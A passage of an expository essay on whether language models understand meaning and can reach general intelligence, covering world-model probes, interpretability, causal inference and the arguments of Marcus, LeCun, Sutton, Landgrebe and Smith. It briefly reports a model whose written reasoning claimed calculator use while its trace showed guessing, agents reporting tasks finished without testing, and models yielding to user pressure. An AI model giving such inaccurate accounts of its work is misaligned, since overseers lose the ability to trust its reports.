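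The point about readers is a good reason to distrust fluency as a sign of understanding. But it is not evidence that understanding is absent, since readers would interpret a text the same way whether or not its source meant anything. It also doesn't explain results that can be checked without a reader's interpretation, such as a program that passes its tests or a proof that proof-checking software accepts. That is why Aaronson could turn the phrase against the critics after the Riemann proof.

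### What text contains and what other training adds

One reply is that text contains information about the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that a model trained on random marks would learn no meaning, but points out that people produce ordinary writing while dealing with things, and its patterns reflect those dealings. Suppose a learner receives thousands of sentences that each give only the distance between two towns. With enough of them, it can reconstruct the map, except for which way is north and whether the map is a mirror image. It can then give correct distances for pairs of towns that no sentence mentioned. It still cannot point to any of the towns, but once someone shows it where three of them are, as long as they are not in a straight line, it can locate all the others.

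Real models have learned structure of this kind. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which calls its version of the story the "Statistician Octopus," describes separately trained language and vision models. A simple linear transformation maps the lists of numbers that represent words onto those that represent images, accurately enough to find the right visual concept from a word. This is strong evidence that text preserves much of how things in the world relate to one another. It does not refute Bender and Koller, because the octopus would still need a little help. Someone has to supply the transformation, and if researchers fit it using words already matched with pictures, those matches serve the same purpose as the three towns.

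*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a mathematical result by William Merrill and colleagues, who showed that the assertions in a text can let a learner emulate meaning, but only if the language satisfies a strong condition. So whether text alone is enough depends partly on the language, and the general claim that it never helps is too strong.

A second reply is that developers now train models on more than text. Bender and Koller's argument covers systems trained only to predict strings. They say a system could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with photographs or other data about the world, to the extent that those data reflect what people intend. Colleagues also pointed out to them that Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner able to interpret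 those tests would have partial grounding, meaning some connection between the symbols and what they stand for.

Reinforcement learning on code goes further, because the reward depends on what the program does when it runs. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, so this training provides evidence about both the program's text and its meaning. Their argument therefore no longer applies to the leading models' understanding of programming languages. Images and actions can provide similar evidence about ropes and coconuts, but less about what a speaker wants.

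Critics today tend to emphasize what LLMs lack as speakers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view of Goddu and colleagues that current LLMs have no genuine beliefs or understanding. It adds that people learn language by communicating with others in a shared situation, which LLM training does not provide. Some philosophers reply that a system without a body can still refer to things. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* grants that an LLM does not understand language as a human conversation partner does, but denies that this settles whether its words refer to anything.

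Understanding may be a matter of degree. Bender and Koller themselves write that BERT had probably learned "something about meaning," which they call a useful but incomplete reflection of actual meaning. Such partial competence can be flexible. In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2026), Chang reports that every leading model tested answered 11 to "8 − 3" after being given two worked examples that used the minus sign for addition, as a person might. Chang still regards LLMs as stores of patterns that cannot reach AGI alone. The field "remains deeply divided," according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Part of the reason is that the two sides have different criteria for understanding.

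### A board game inside a network

The definition of a stochastic parrot includes a testable claim about mechanism. If a model only stitches linguistic forms together, nothing inside it should represent the situation the text describes. To refute this, researchers would have to find such a representation and show that the model's output depends on it. Evidence that the output follows surface patterns, and goes wrong when they don't match the situation, would support the critics.

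*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small test of this kind with Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes color. The researchers trained a language model to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves such as "C4," with no rules, no board and no information about which squares were neighbors. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Another copy, trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02 percent on sequences absent from its training, which it could not have achieved by memorizing games.

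To find out whether the network tracked the board, the researchers trained a probe, which is a much smaller network that takes the first network's internal activity as input and predicts whether each square is black, white or empty. The best probe's predictions were wrong for 1.7 percent of squares, compared with 26 percent for the same kind of probe applied to a network with random weights.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used its internal board. They adjusted its internal activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had switched color, then let the network continue. If its predictions depended on the internal board, they should now be legal on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors in the predicted moves, compared with the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no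 legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found a simpler, linear code for the board (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023).

The parrot description is wrong in this small setting, because the network computed the state of a board that never appeared in its data and used it to choose moves. But the result doesn't refute the strict argument about meaning. The state of an Othello board follows from the list of moves, so the text contained all the information needed to compute it, whereas text doesn't contain the objects that words such as "coconut" refer to. The link between the network's activity and the squares also came from the researchers' probe, which learned from correctly labeled boards.

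Later work found that the internal board is less complete than it first seemed. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave Othello networks small new tasks whose answers depended on the board and examined how the networks extended those answers to other positions. The networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. Training on Othello moves still helped. A transformer, the kind of network behind most LLMs, correctly identified which color had more discs 95.6 percent of the time after that training and 75.4 percent without it. The networks seem to have learned mainly the parts of the board that matter for predicting moves.

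### Intermediate steps in Claude

Othello is a toy problem, but Anthropic's researchers have looked for similar structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from 2024. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they describe identifying features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and following how some features activate others as the model produces an answer.

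VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* describes a test in which a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active first and then led to "Austin," although the model could have stored a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin." When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento." As in the Othello experiment, changing an internal representation changed the output as the researchers' interpretation of it predicted. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports another test, in which the researchers replaced the feature for "antonym" with the one for "synonym," and the model's answer changed from "large" to "little."

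The researchers also asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it." Features for "rabbit" were already active at the start of the second line, and the model then wrote a line that led up to that word. It prepared the word well in advance, even though it was trained to produce one token at a time. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* also describes features that the model uses in several languages. The model shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did, as one would expect if larger models rely more on concepts than on particular words.

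These findings count against the idea that the model merely follows which words tend to go together, but they do not show that its feature for Texas refers to Texas. A critic can say that the feature is connected only to other words, as in Harnad's dictionary. To answer this, researchers would have to show that the same feature guides the model correctly in dealing with the place itself, for example in recognizing it in satellite images. The evidence also consists of selected cases, and the company was studying its own product, though some of the cases were unflattering. On one math problem, Claude's written reasoning described using a calculator, while the trace showed that it had guessed.

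### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Vafa and colleagues also ran the best-known experiment on the skeptical side, which tested whether a network that could predict orbits would learn anything like Isaac Newton's law of gravity. Johannes Kepler had described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton later explained the orbits by a force that grows with the two masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them, a law that also applies to other problems.

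Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect even for systems that were not in its training data, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then retrained it to predict the force on a planet, using correct values for 1 percent of the points in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

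In a larger version of the test, the researchers used software to search for a formula that fit the network's predicted forces. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass, which did not depend on distance at all. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

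Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the setup used by Vafa and colleagues, who had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the network therefore treated neighboring positions as no more related than two random words. It never fully learned which bins were close together, and without accurate distances it could not compute a force. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

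Even then the network did not find Newton's law until they limited how far back it could look. For short time steps, Newton's law gives a planet's next position from the last two:

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-GM\,\Delta t^2\,\frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one adds the pull of the sun. When the network received only two positions, a linear probe could recover the force from its internal activity with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. When it received 100 positions, that figure fell to about 0.9, but a probe could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. With the longer record, the network fitted a curve to past positions and extended it, as Kepler did. Its predictions also improved, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

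So the same kind of network can learn either account, and the training objective alone does not favor the deeper one. The remedy was also easier in Liu's experiment than it would have been in the original, because all of Liu's planets orbited a sun of the same mass, and two positions were therefore enough to determine the third. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the masses of the stars varied up to tenfold, so two positions would not have been enough to determine the strength of the gravitational pull.

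Both experiments support the criticism that a system can predict very well without finding the mechanism behind what it predicts, and may then fail when a new task depends on that mechanism. They do not directly support the octopus argument, which is about a missing connection between words and things, because the network's data were the positions of planets.

Vafa and colleagues also gave a version of the force problem to three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the full path of a planet and the correct force at 10 of 450 points, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. This comes closer to what Bender and Koller had in mind, since the models' training text contains plenty of physics, including the law, yet they failed to apply it here. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and they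 tested only five solar systems, so the test is weak evidence even about those three models.

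## The view that today's models lack essential parts of intelligence

The network that predicted orbits without finding gravity had received only the positions of planets. It could not push a planet or change a star's mass to see what would happen. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on probability and causation, thinks this kind of restriction explains much of what machine learning lacks. Among other critics, Gary Marcus thinks today's models need explicit rules and symbols, while Yann LeCun thinks they need a model of the physical world. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks they need to keep learning from their own experience.

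### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, often called the ladder of causation. The first is association, or what we can infer about one thing from observing another. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, which a shop can learn from its sales records. The second is intervention, or what will happen if someone changes something, such as by doubling the price of toothpaste. Old records may mislead here, because the shop may have raised its prices only when demand was high. The third is counterfactuals, or what would have happened if something in the past had been different, such as whether yesterday's customer would still have bought the toothpaste at twice the price.

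Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Its doctors give a drug to 80 percent of the severe patients and 20 percent of the mild ones, with these results:

| | Took the drug | Recovered | Did not take it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

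Overall, 58 percent of patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 72 percent of those who didn't. Yet the recovery rate was 10 points higher with the drug among both severe and mild cases. The overall comparison is misleading because the doctors gave the drug mostly to patients who were already likely to do badly.

To work out what would happen if everyone took the drug, apply the recovery rates of those who took it to the whole hospital, half severe and half mild. Pearl writes $do(\cdot)$ for an intervention, to distinguish it from an observation:

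$$P(\text{recover}\mid do(\text{drug}))=\sum_{s}P(s)\,P(\text{recover}\mid \text{drug},s)=0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.9=0.70$$

Here $s$ is the severity of the illness. The same calculation gives 60 percent if no one receives the drug. The drug helps, although it looked harmful in the raw comparison.

The error can also go the other way. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) constructs a case in which patients who take a drug are 43 percentage points more likely to survive than those who don't. But only 25 percent would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40 percent if no one did. The doctors in the example were good at picking the patients the drug would help.

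An experiment would correct both mistakes but leave counterfactual questions open. Suppose a trial gives the first hospital's drug to severe patients at random and finds that 50 percent recover with it and 40 percent without. The trial can't settle whether the drug made the difference for a particular patient who took it and recovered. The drug may have rescued 10 percent of the patients and harmed nobody, in which case the chance that it rescued this one is 10 in 50, or 20 percent. Or it may have rescued 50 percent and harmed another 40 percent, who would have recovered without it, in which case it certainly rescued this patient. The trial's results would be the same either way, because no patient can both take the drug and go without it.

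### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

The figure of 70 percent assumes that the patients' severity came first and influenced both the doctors' choices and the recoveries, which cannot be learned from the table. Suppose instead that the doctors gave out the drug by tossing a coin and recorded severity a week later, after the drug had made many of the patients worse. The table could be the same, but the two groups would have been alike at the start, so the raw comparison would be correct: 58 percent would recover if everyone took the drug, and 72 percent if no one did. The same thousand records fit both a drug that helps and a drug that harms, and more records of the same kind would not settle which it is.

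Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. Their theorem is about structural causal models, which consist of one equation for each observed variable. The equation sets the variable's value from other variables and from unobserved chance factors. A complete model of this kind determines the answers to questions at all three levels. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, for almost every model $M^*$ and any two levels $i<j$, there is another model $M$ with

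$$M\sim_i M^*\quad\text{but}\quad M\not\sim_j M^*$$

where $\sim_i$ means that the two models give the same answers to every question at level $i$. "Almost every" has a precise sense: if someone drew models at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero.

Associations alone never settle every question about interventions, a result that also appears in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021). Experiments, however, can sometimes settle questions about what would have happened otherwise. For example, if a lamp is on exactly when its switch is on, with no element of chance, experiments with the switch also show what would have happened had someone not pressed it.

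The theorem matters to the argument about AI because it holds at any scale. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that a system that can represent only questions at one level cannot draw conclusions at a higher one, however much data or computing time it has. Pearl had already written in *The Book of Why* (2018) that deep learning has given us machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence," as quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl*.

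Bareinboim and colleagues also warn against taking the theorem as proof that nobody can infer causes from observations. People who know how a situation works can combine that knowledge with the data. The calculation of 70 percent, for example, relied on the assumption that severity came first. Much of causal inference research is about which assumptions are enough for which conclusions. So the theorem limits AI systems only if they have no information besides passive observations.

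### Agents that act and texts that report experiments

AI agents have more than that, because they act. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves put reinforcement learning at the level of intervention. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) also puts multi-armed bandits there. In these problems, named after slot machines, a program has to find out which of several options gives the highest reward by trying them. A coding agent does something similar when it changes one line of a program, runs it again and compares the results. If the agent had only read records of other people's changes, it would face the hospital's problem, since programmers mostly edit code that is already broken.

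An agent can learn from an experiment only about the system the experiment acts on, and most of what agents can change is inside a computer. For example, an agent learns nothing about a drug by testing a program.

Training text also contains causal information. When a medical paper reports that patients randomly assigned to receive a drug recovered more often than the others, it gives the result of an intervention. Other sentences state causal assumptions, such as that doctors judge how ill a patient is before choosing a treatment. Writers also discuss counterfactuals when they assign blame. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that answering a question at one level takes knowledge from that level or a higher one, but they do not require the learner to have collected that knowledge itself. For example, most people who know that smoking causes cancer learned it from others, without running a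 trial.

A skeptic can answer that repeating a reported cause is much easier than working out a new one, and that finding out whether models can work out new ones takes tests of their causal reasoning, not the theorem. Chang reports poor results for OpenAI's GPT-5 line. On counterfactual questions, a score that Chang calls "safety" fell to 20 percent for the most capable model, and more capable models were more likely to give in to pressure from users. Those models are older than the leading ones of December 2026. Chang also blames the failures on how the models use what they have learned, which is a different complaint from Pearl's.

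### Marcus's case for symbols

According to Marcus, today's models fall short in how their neural networks handle rules. Symbolic AI, the main approach in the field's early decades, uses rules that people write and a program applies. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes Cyc, a symbolic AI project that Doug Lenat started in 1984 and that now holds more than 25 million statements. Given that people love their children and smile when they see someone they love, Cyc can work out that you would smile if you saw your child. Rules like these are clear and apply to new cases immediately, but they have many exceptions and people have to write them. In the 1980s, programs built on experts' rules saved one computer manufacturer tens of millions of dollars a year, according to a column in Infobae. But these programs learned nothing and failed in unforeseen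 situations.

Marcus argues in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that neural networks learn well but generalize poorly. He has held since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that they need some of the tools of algebra and computer code, above all variables. A rule such as $y=x$ contains a variable, so it applies to every number, including ones nobody has tried.

An example from Marcus's early work shows what can go wrong without one. A simple network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only on even numbers, which all end in 0. A person would conclude that the output is always the same as the input. A network with a separate output unit for each digit can reach a perfect training score if its last unit always produces 0. It then returns 1010 when given 1011.

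Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with symbolic programs, and some need far less data than networks alone. The researcher Jiayuan Mao used a network to recognize objects in pictures and a symbolic program to answer questions about their arrangement, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. According to *Scientific American*, a network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy, while the hybrid needed a tenth as many and reached 92 percent with a hundredth as many. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls such combinations the most promising route to systems that both recognize patterns and reason reliably.

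Sutton objects on historical grounds, arguing in the 2019 essay "The bitter lesson" that AI researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs and lost to simpler methods that used more computing power for search and learning. Sutton told *Nature* in 2025 that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake." This view is compatible with Mao's result, because built-in structure can save a great deal of data at first and still lose its advantage once data and computing become cheap enough.

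But the bitter lesson isn't an argument against all symbolic methods, because search is one of them. Google's AlphaGo, which beat a grandmaster at Go, searched a tree of possible moves far too large to examine in full. It used a neural network to pick the promising moves, so supporters of either view can cite it.

LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. One technical difficulty is that a rule of the form "if A, then B" either applies or it doesn't, so a small change to the network's weights usually doesn't change the result, which gives training no direction in which to adjust them. Some researchers avoid the problem by letting a statement be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

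### The software around the model

Marcus now says that the companies have adopted this program without admitting it. According to Infobae, he said in an interview published on November 7, 2026, that nobody simply makes language models bigger anymore, and that the companies mislead the public by suggesting otherwise. He dates the change to late 2023, when the companies began surrounding their models with ordinary programming. He thinks they keep quiet out of pride and because a simple story makes it easier to raise money.

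A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the more than 500,000 lines of the harness for Claude Code, its programming agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus singled out a part with 486 branching points, built from the if–then rules of classical AI, and called Claude Code neurosymbolic and a "massive vindication." Marcus also counts any system that runs computer code as partly symbolic, and has pointed out that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on Lean, a symbolic proof checker.

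Rules outside the model do give guarantees that training has not. On OpenAI's 2024 test of whether a model could answer in an exact format, training alone got the model to 93 percent, and adding a programmed rule that blocked any other format raised this to 100 percent. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for businesses, gives the example of an assistant that handles refunds. The model may sometimes fail to follow an instruction that forbids refunds above $500, but it cannot get around a limit in the program that makes the payment.

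The counterargument is that the system's ability still comes mostly from the model. The columnist cites an estimate that 98.4 percent of Claude Code's lines are infrastructure around a simple loop, but a count of lines does not measure what each part contributes. Without the model, none of that infrastructure could design a program. A better comparison keeps the infrastructure, or harness, fixed and changes the model. With the same minimal harness, the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games, rose from 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 81.2 percent in November. No harness could have made a model that scored 0.5 percent do well, but the harness does matter. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9 percent with the minimal harness and 99.1 percent with one adapted to its own memory functions.

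As the models improve, they also need less help. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July that the team deletes instructions and code with every new model. Apart from the visual interface, most of what remains handles security, permissions and automatic checks.

Marcus was right that companies would find symbolic tools useful. In 2001 he made the more ambitious claim that networks without built-in variables and rules would not generalize properly, and a permission check wrapped around a model is no evidence for that. If any model that can run code counts as neurosymbolic, then almost every useful AI system is neurosymbolic. The models also write much of the symbolic code they run, so the networks must already have whatever ability that takes.

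Infobae reports that Marcus considers the current additions patches and thinks the field has to start again from scratch. In Marcus's 2020 plan, combining networks with symbols was only the first step, to be followed by better knowledge, reasoning and models of the world.

### World models and long chains of steps

LeCun shares the last of those aims. In *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, Marcus claimed him as a convert because he had joined a company working on reasoning and world models. A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they change. A robot with a good one could predict what would happen to a full cup if it moved its arm quickly or slowly, and choose the slower movement without having to spill anything first. LeCun's design learns to predict a more abstract summary of the scene rather than every pixel of a future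 image, since most of that detail is irrelevant or unpredictable.

LeCun thinks that text contains too little information for learning such a model, and supports this with an estimate reported in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A language model may train on 20 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and in that time the eyes have sent the brain about 100 terabytes, at roughly 2 megabytes a second. So a small child has taken in at least as much data as a leading model, most of it about the physical world.

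The estimate shows how much information the senses deliver, but not that intelligence requires it. Successive images on the retina are nearly identical, which makes much of the 100 terabytes repetitive. Children who are born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still learn to speak and reason. But they have touch, hearing and movement, which text-trained models lack, so LeCun could still be right that some direct contact with the world is necessary.

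Another of LeCun's arguments, which LeCun has made in talks since 2023, is about the way language models produce answers one token at a time. If each step has a probability $\varepsilon$ of going wrong, and a mistake can never be repaired, the probability of getting through $n$ steps without one is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, only 37 percent of its 100-step answers will be correct, and almost none of its 1,000-step answers will be. On this view, long tasks need a system that plans ahead, and small improvements in accuracy will not be enough.

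The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that nobody notices a mistake. Suppose a check catches 90 percent of the wrong steps, never rejects a correct one, and has the model redo whatever it catches. The chance that an accepted step is wrong falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. Over 1,000 steps, the success rate is still only 36 percent. The length of task a model can manage therefore depends on how good the checking is. In a formal proof, where software checks every step, length is no obstacle by itself. In work that nobody can check automatically, a model has to find its own mistakes, and it may miss them for the same reasons it made them.

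Practical experience fits this. Infobae's columnist recalls that until 2025, a model left to run for ten steps in a row would report a task as finished without testing anything, forget the middle of a long job, or fail to recover when a tool returned an error. All three faults still occur, but less often, partly because the models are better and partly because the software now tests the work before accepting it.

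Chang accepts LeCun's description of language models as fast and automatic but disagrees about the remedy. Chang argues that a world model would give a system more to draw on but would not determine what counts as evidence or when to stop. Chang would keep the language model and add a layer that checks whether the model's reasoning supports its answers, remembers earlier commitments and decides when to decline to answer.

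### Learning from experience

Sutton's diagnosis differs from LeCun's. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an animal learns to predict what will happen. The animal has goals, acts on them and adjusts when the result surprises it. A model learning from text gets no such correction, because its output changes nothing in the world the text describes.

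Reinforcement learning partly answers this objection, since a model rewarded for writing programs that work is learning from the consequences of its own actions. For most models, though, this learning ends before release. The developers fix the weights, so every conversation starts from the same point. Sutton thinks today's systems most obviously lack continual learning, the ability to go on improving while in use.

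Training a model continuously doesn't work well. A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so changing them to fit new data can damage what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A model that can write both French and Python is likely to get worse at French if it trains for a long time on only Python. Mixing old examples into the new training helps, but this is slow and expensive to do after every working day. A company would also have to test the model again each time it changed.

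Developers get around this by having an agent save notes outside the model, such as a client's preference for short reports, and read them before the next job. An agent can also pick up a new rule from examples in the conversation, as the models in Chang's experiment did when the minus sign meant addition. This works about as well as remembering for facts and preferences, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as knowing how a particular team argues or when a colleague's "fine" means no.

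Nobody knows how much of a job depends on that kind of skill, so it is unclear how much notes can help. The lack of continual learning is a good reason to doubt that current systems can replace an experienced employee, but a weaker reason to think that AGI is decades away. Shane Legg also considers continual learning a missing piece, but still expected minimal AGI within a few years.

### Cars, robots and Moravec's paradox

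LeCun's best-known evidence comes from the physical world. On November 22, 2026, Elon Musk responded to the Riemann proof by announcing that superintelligence had arrived, and LeCun replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence." As quoted by NDTV, LeCun pointed out that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, while companies with billions of hours of training data still had no level-5 car. A level-5 car drives without human help in all conditions (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). LeCun also compared robots unfavorably with eight-year-olds and implied that they compare poorly with cats too.

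The roboticist Hans Moravec described the same pattern in the 1980s. Computers could already play checkers and do well on intelligence tests, but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. Moravec attributed this paradox to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these abilities are highly refined and feel effortless to us. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because we are not very good at it. The availability of data also helps explain the gap today. The internet contains an enormous amount of writing, and software can check a proof, but there is no comparable record of how hard to grip a wet glass.

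NDTV also reports several objections from people who replied to LeCun's post. One wrote that the 17-year-old had really had 17 years of training. This is true, and it makes learning to drive in 20 hours much less impressive. But it also supports LeCun's explanation, because those years were mostly spent learning things other than driving. If general experience of the world makes driving easy to learn, then a system without that experience lacks something useful.

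Another wrote that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying customers, however level 5 was defined. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has carried members of the public with nobody in the driver's seat since 2020. By the company's own comparisons, its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The cars operate only in places the company has prepared for, and remote staff can advise them when they get stuck, so they do not meet LeCun's standard. But they do show that a machine can drive more safely than people in a wide range of ordinary conditions without first acquiring a child's understanding of the world.

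A third person compared LeCun's post to mocking ChatGPT in 2024 for failing to count the letters in "strawberry." Many such complaints have gone out of date quickly, but most of them concerned language, where developers had plenty of data, so that pattern is a less reliable guide to how fast robots will improve.

The evidence from robots is more favorable to the skeptics. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a 2026 Tufts University study that tested two vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of blocks to another place one at a time, never putting a larger block on a smaller one. With three blocks, the better model succeeded 34 percent of the time. A hybrid that used a network for perception and a symbolic planner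 to choose moves succeeded 95 percent of the time and used far less energy. With four blocks, which none of the systems had practiced, the hybrid succeeded 78 percent of the time, while the two vision-language-action models never finished.

Compounding errors alone don't explain that last result. The three-block puzzle takes at least seven moves, so a 34 percent success rate corresponds to about 86 percent accuracy per move. At that rate, a robot would still finish the 15 moves of the four-block puzzle about one time in ten. The networks seem to have learned the three-block solution without the general rule behind it, much as Marcus's copying network learned to end every number in 0.

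The planner had an advantage because the Tower of Hanoi, unlike washing up after dinner, has a few exact rules that a programmer can write down. The study also compared the hybrid with networks that control a robot directly, and a leading language model that could write its own planning program might do much better than those networks. That result would count against LeCun's view that a learned model of the physical world is essential, because the robot would have improved through better reasoning in code without one.

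## The view that general intelligence is out of reach for machines

Marcus and LeCun think that a machine with the right parts could be generally intelligent. Other skeptics think that no machine ever will be, or that the question has no clear meaning. Waiting can't confirm that something will never happen, but the premises behind such a claim can often be checked against what AI already does. If those premises also rule out an ability that machines have today, at least one of them is false.

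### Minds as complex systems

In 2020 Elon Musk predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith replied with a book arguing that this will never happen, according to University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022). Saba (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a review with the same title as the book, called it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the argument against its critics. It has three premises and a conclusion:

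1. Human intelligence is the behavior of a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings.
2. A computer can reproduce a system's behavior only by running an adequate mathematical model of it.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. So no computer will ever have general intelligence.

A complex system in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, such as the weather or a stock market, draws in energy from outside, has parts that change what they do, and has a shifting boundary with its surroundings. They do not think the mind is anything beyond the physical, and their argument does not depend on how fast computers are.

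Its formal core is that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average over many players grows by 5 percent a round, but a single player's money shrinks by about 5 percent a round in the long run:

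$$\tfrac12(1.5)+\tfrac12(0.6)=1.05\qquad\text{but}\qquad\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.949$$

After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have an average of about $13,000, but a lucky few hold nearly all the money, and the typical player has about 52 cents. The guarantees of machine learning assume that old and new cases come from the same source, so they don't hold if people and their surroundings never settle into a fixed pattern.

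But this gamble is easy to analyze mathematically, and the best strategy is to stake a quarter of one's money each round, which makes the typical player slowly richer. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is simple but say that real complex systems lack the recurrent patterns that would make them predictable. Their argument therefore depends on how regular human behavior is, which the definition of ergodicity cannot settle. A model can also succeed without a guarantee, as the networks that could memorize random labels showed.

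### Whether a machine needs a model of the brain

One objection to Landgrebe and Smith is that a computer could simulate the brain. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, and the brain is one. Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, which nobody could measure. They make a similar point about the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

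These are good answers to the claim that possibility in principle settles the matter, but they don't establish the second premise, because a machine might be intelligent without reproducing a brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that an AI only has to perform within the range of human ability, and may do so by quite different means. Simon (2023) compares the problem to modeling hurricanes. It may be impossible to predict the minute a particular hurricane will reach land, but a program can still simulate storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, the difficulty of copying one person's brain would be a serious problem for someone who hoped to live on as software, but it need not prevent anyone from building another intelligent system.

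Landgrebe and Smith also argue that an intelligent machine would have to cope with a world full of complex systems, which people do without preparation. Simon doubts that people cope so well. Our best tool for dealing with a hurricane is an imperfect computer model. If imperfect models are good enough for coping, a machine can use them too, and if they are not, people don't meet the standard either. Brains also show that a physical system can respond sensibly to new situations without being designed from a mathematical model, since they evolved.

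On the third premise, Rapaport distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. Alan Turing proved a claim of the second kind when he showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. In their book they appeal partly to the opinions of great physicists, who could be wrong about what later mathematicians will invent.

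### Benchmarks and conversation

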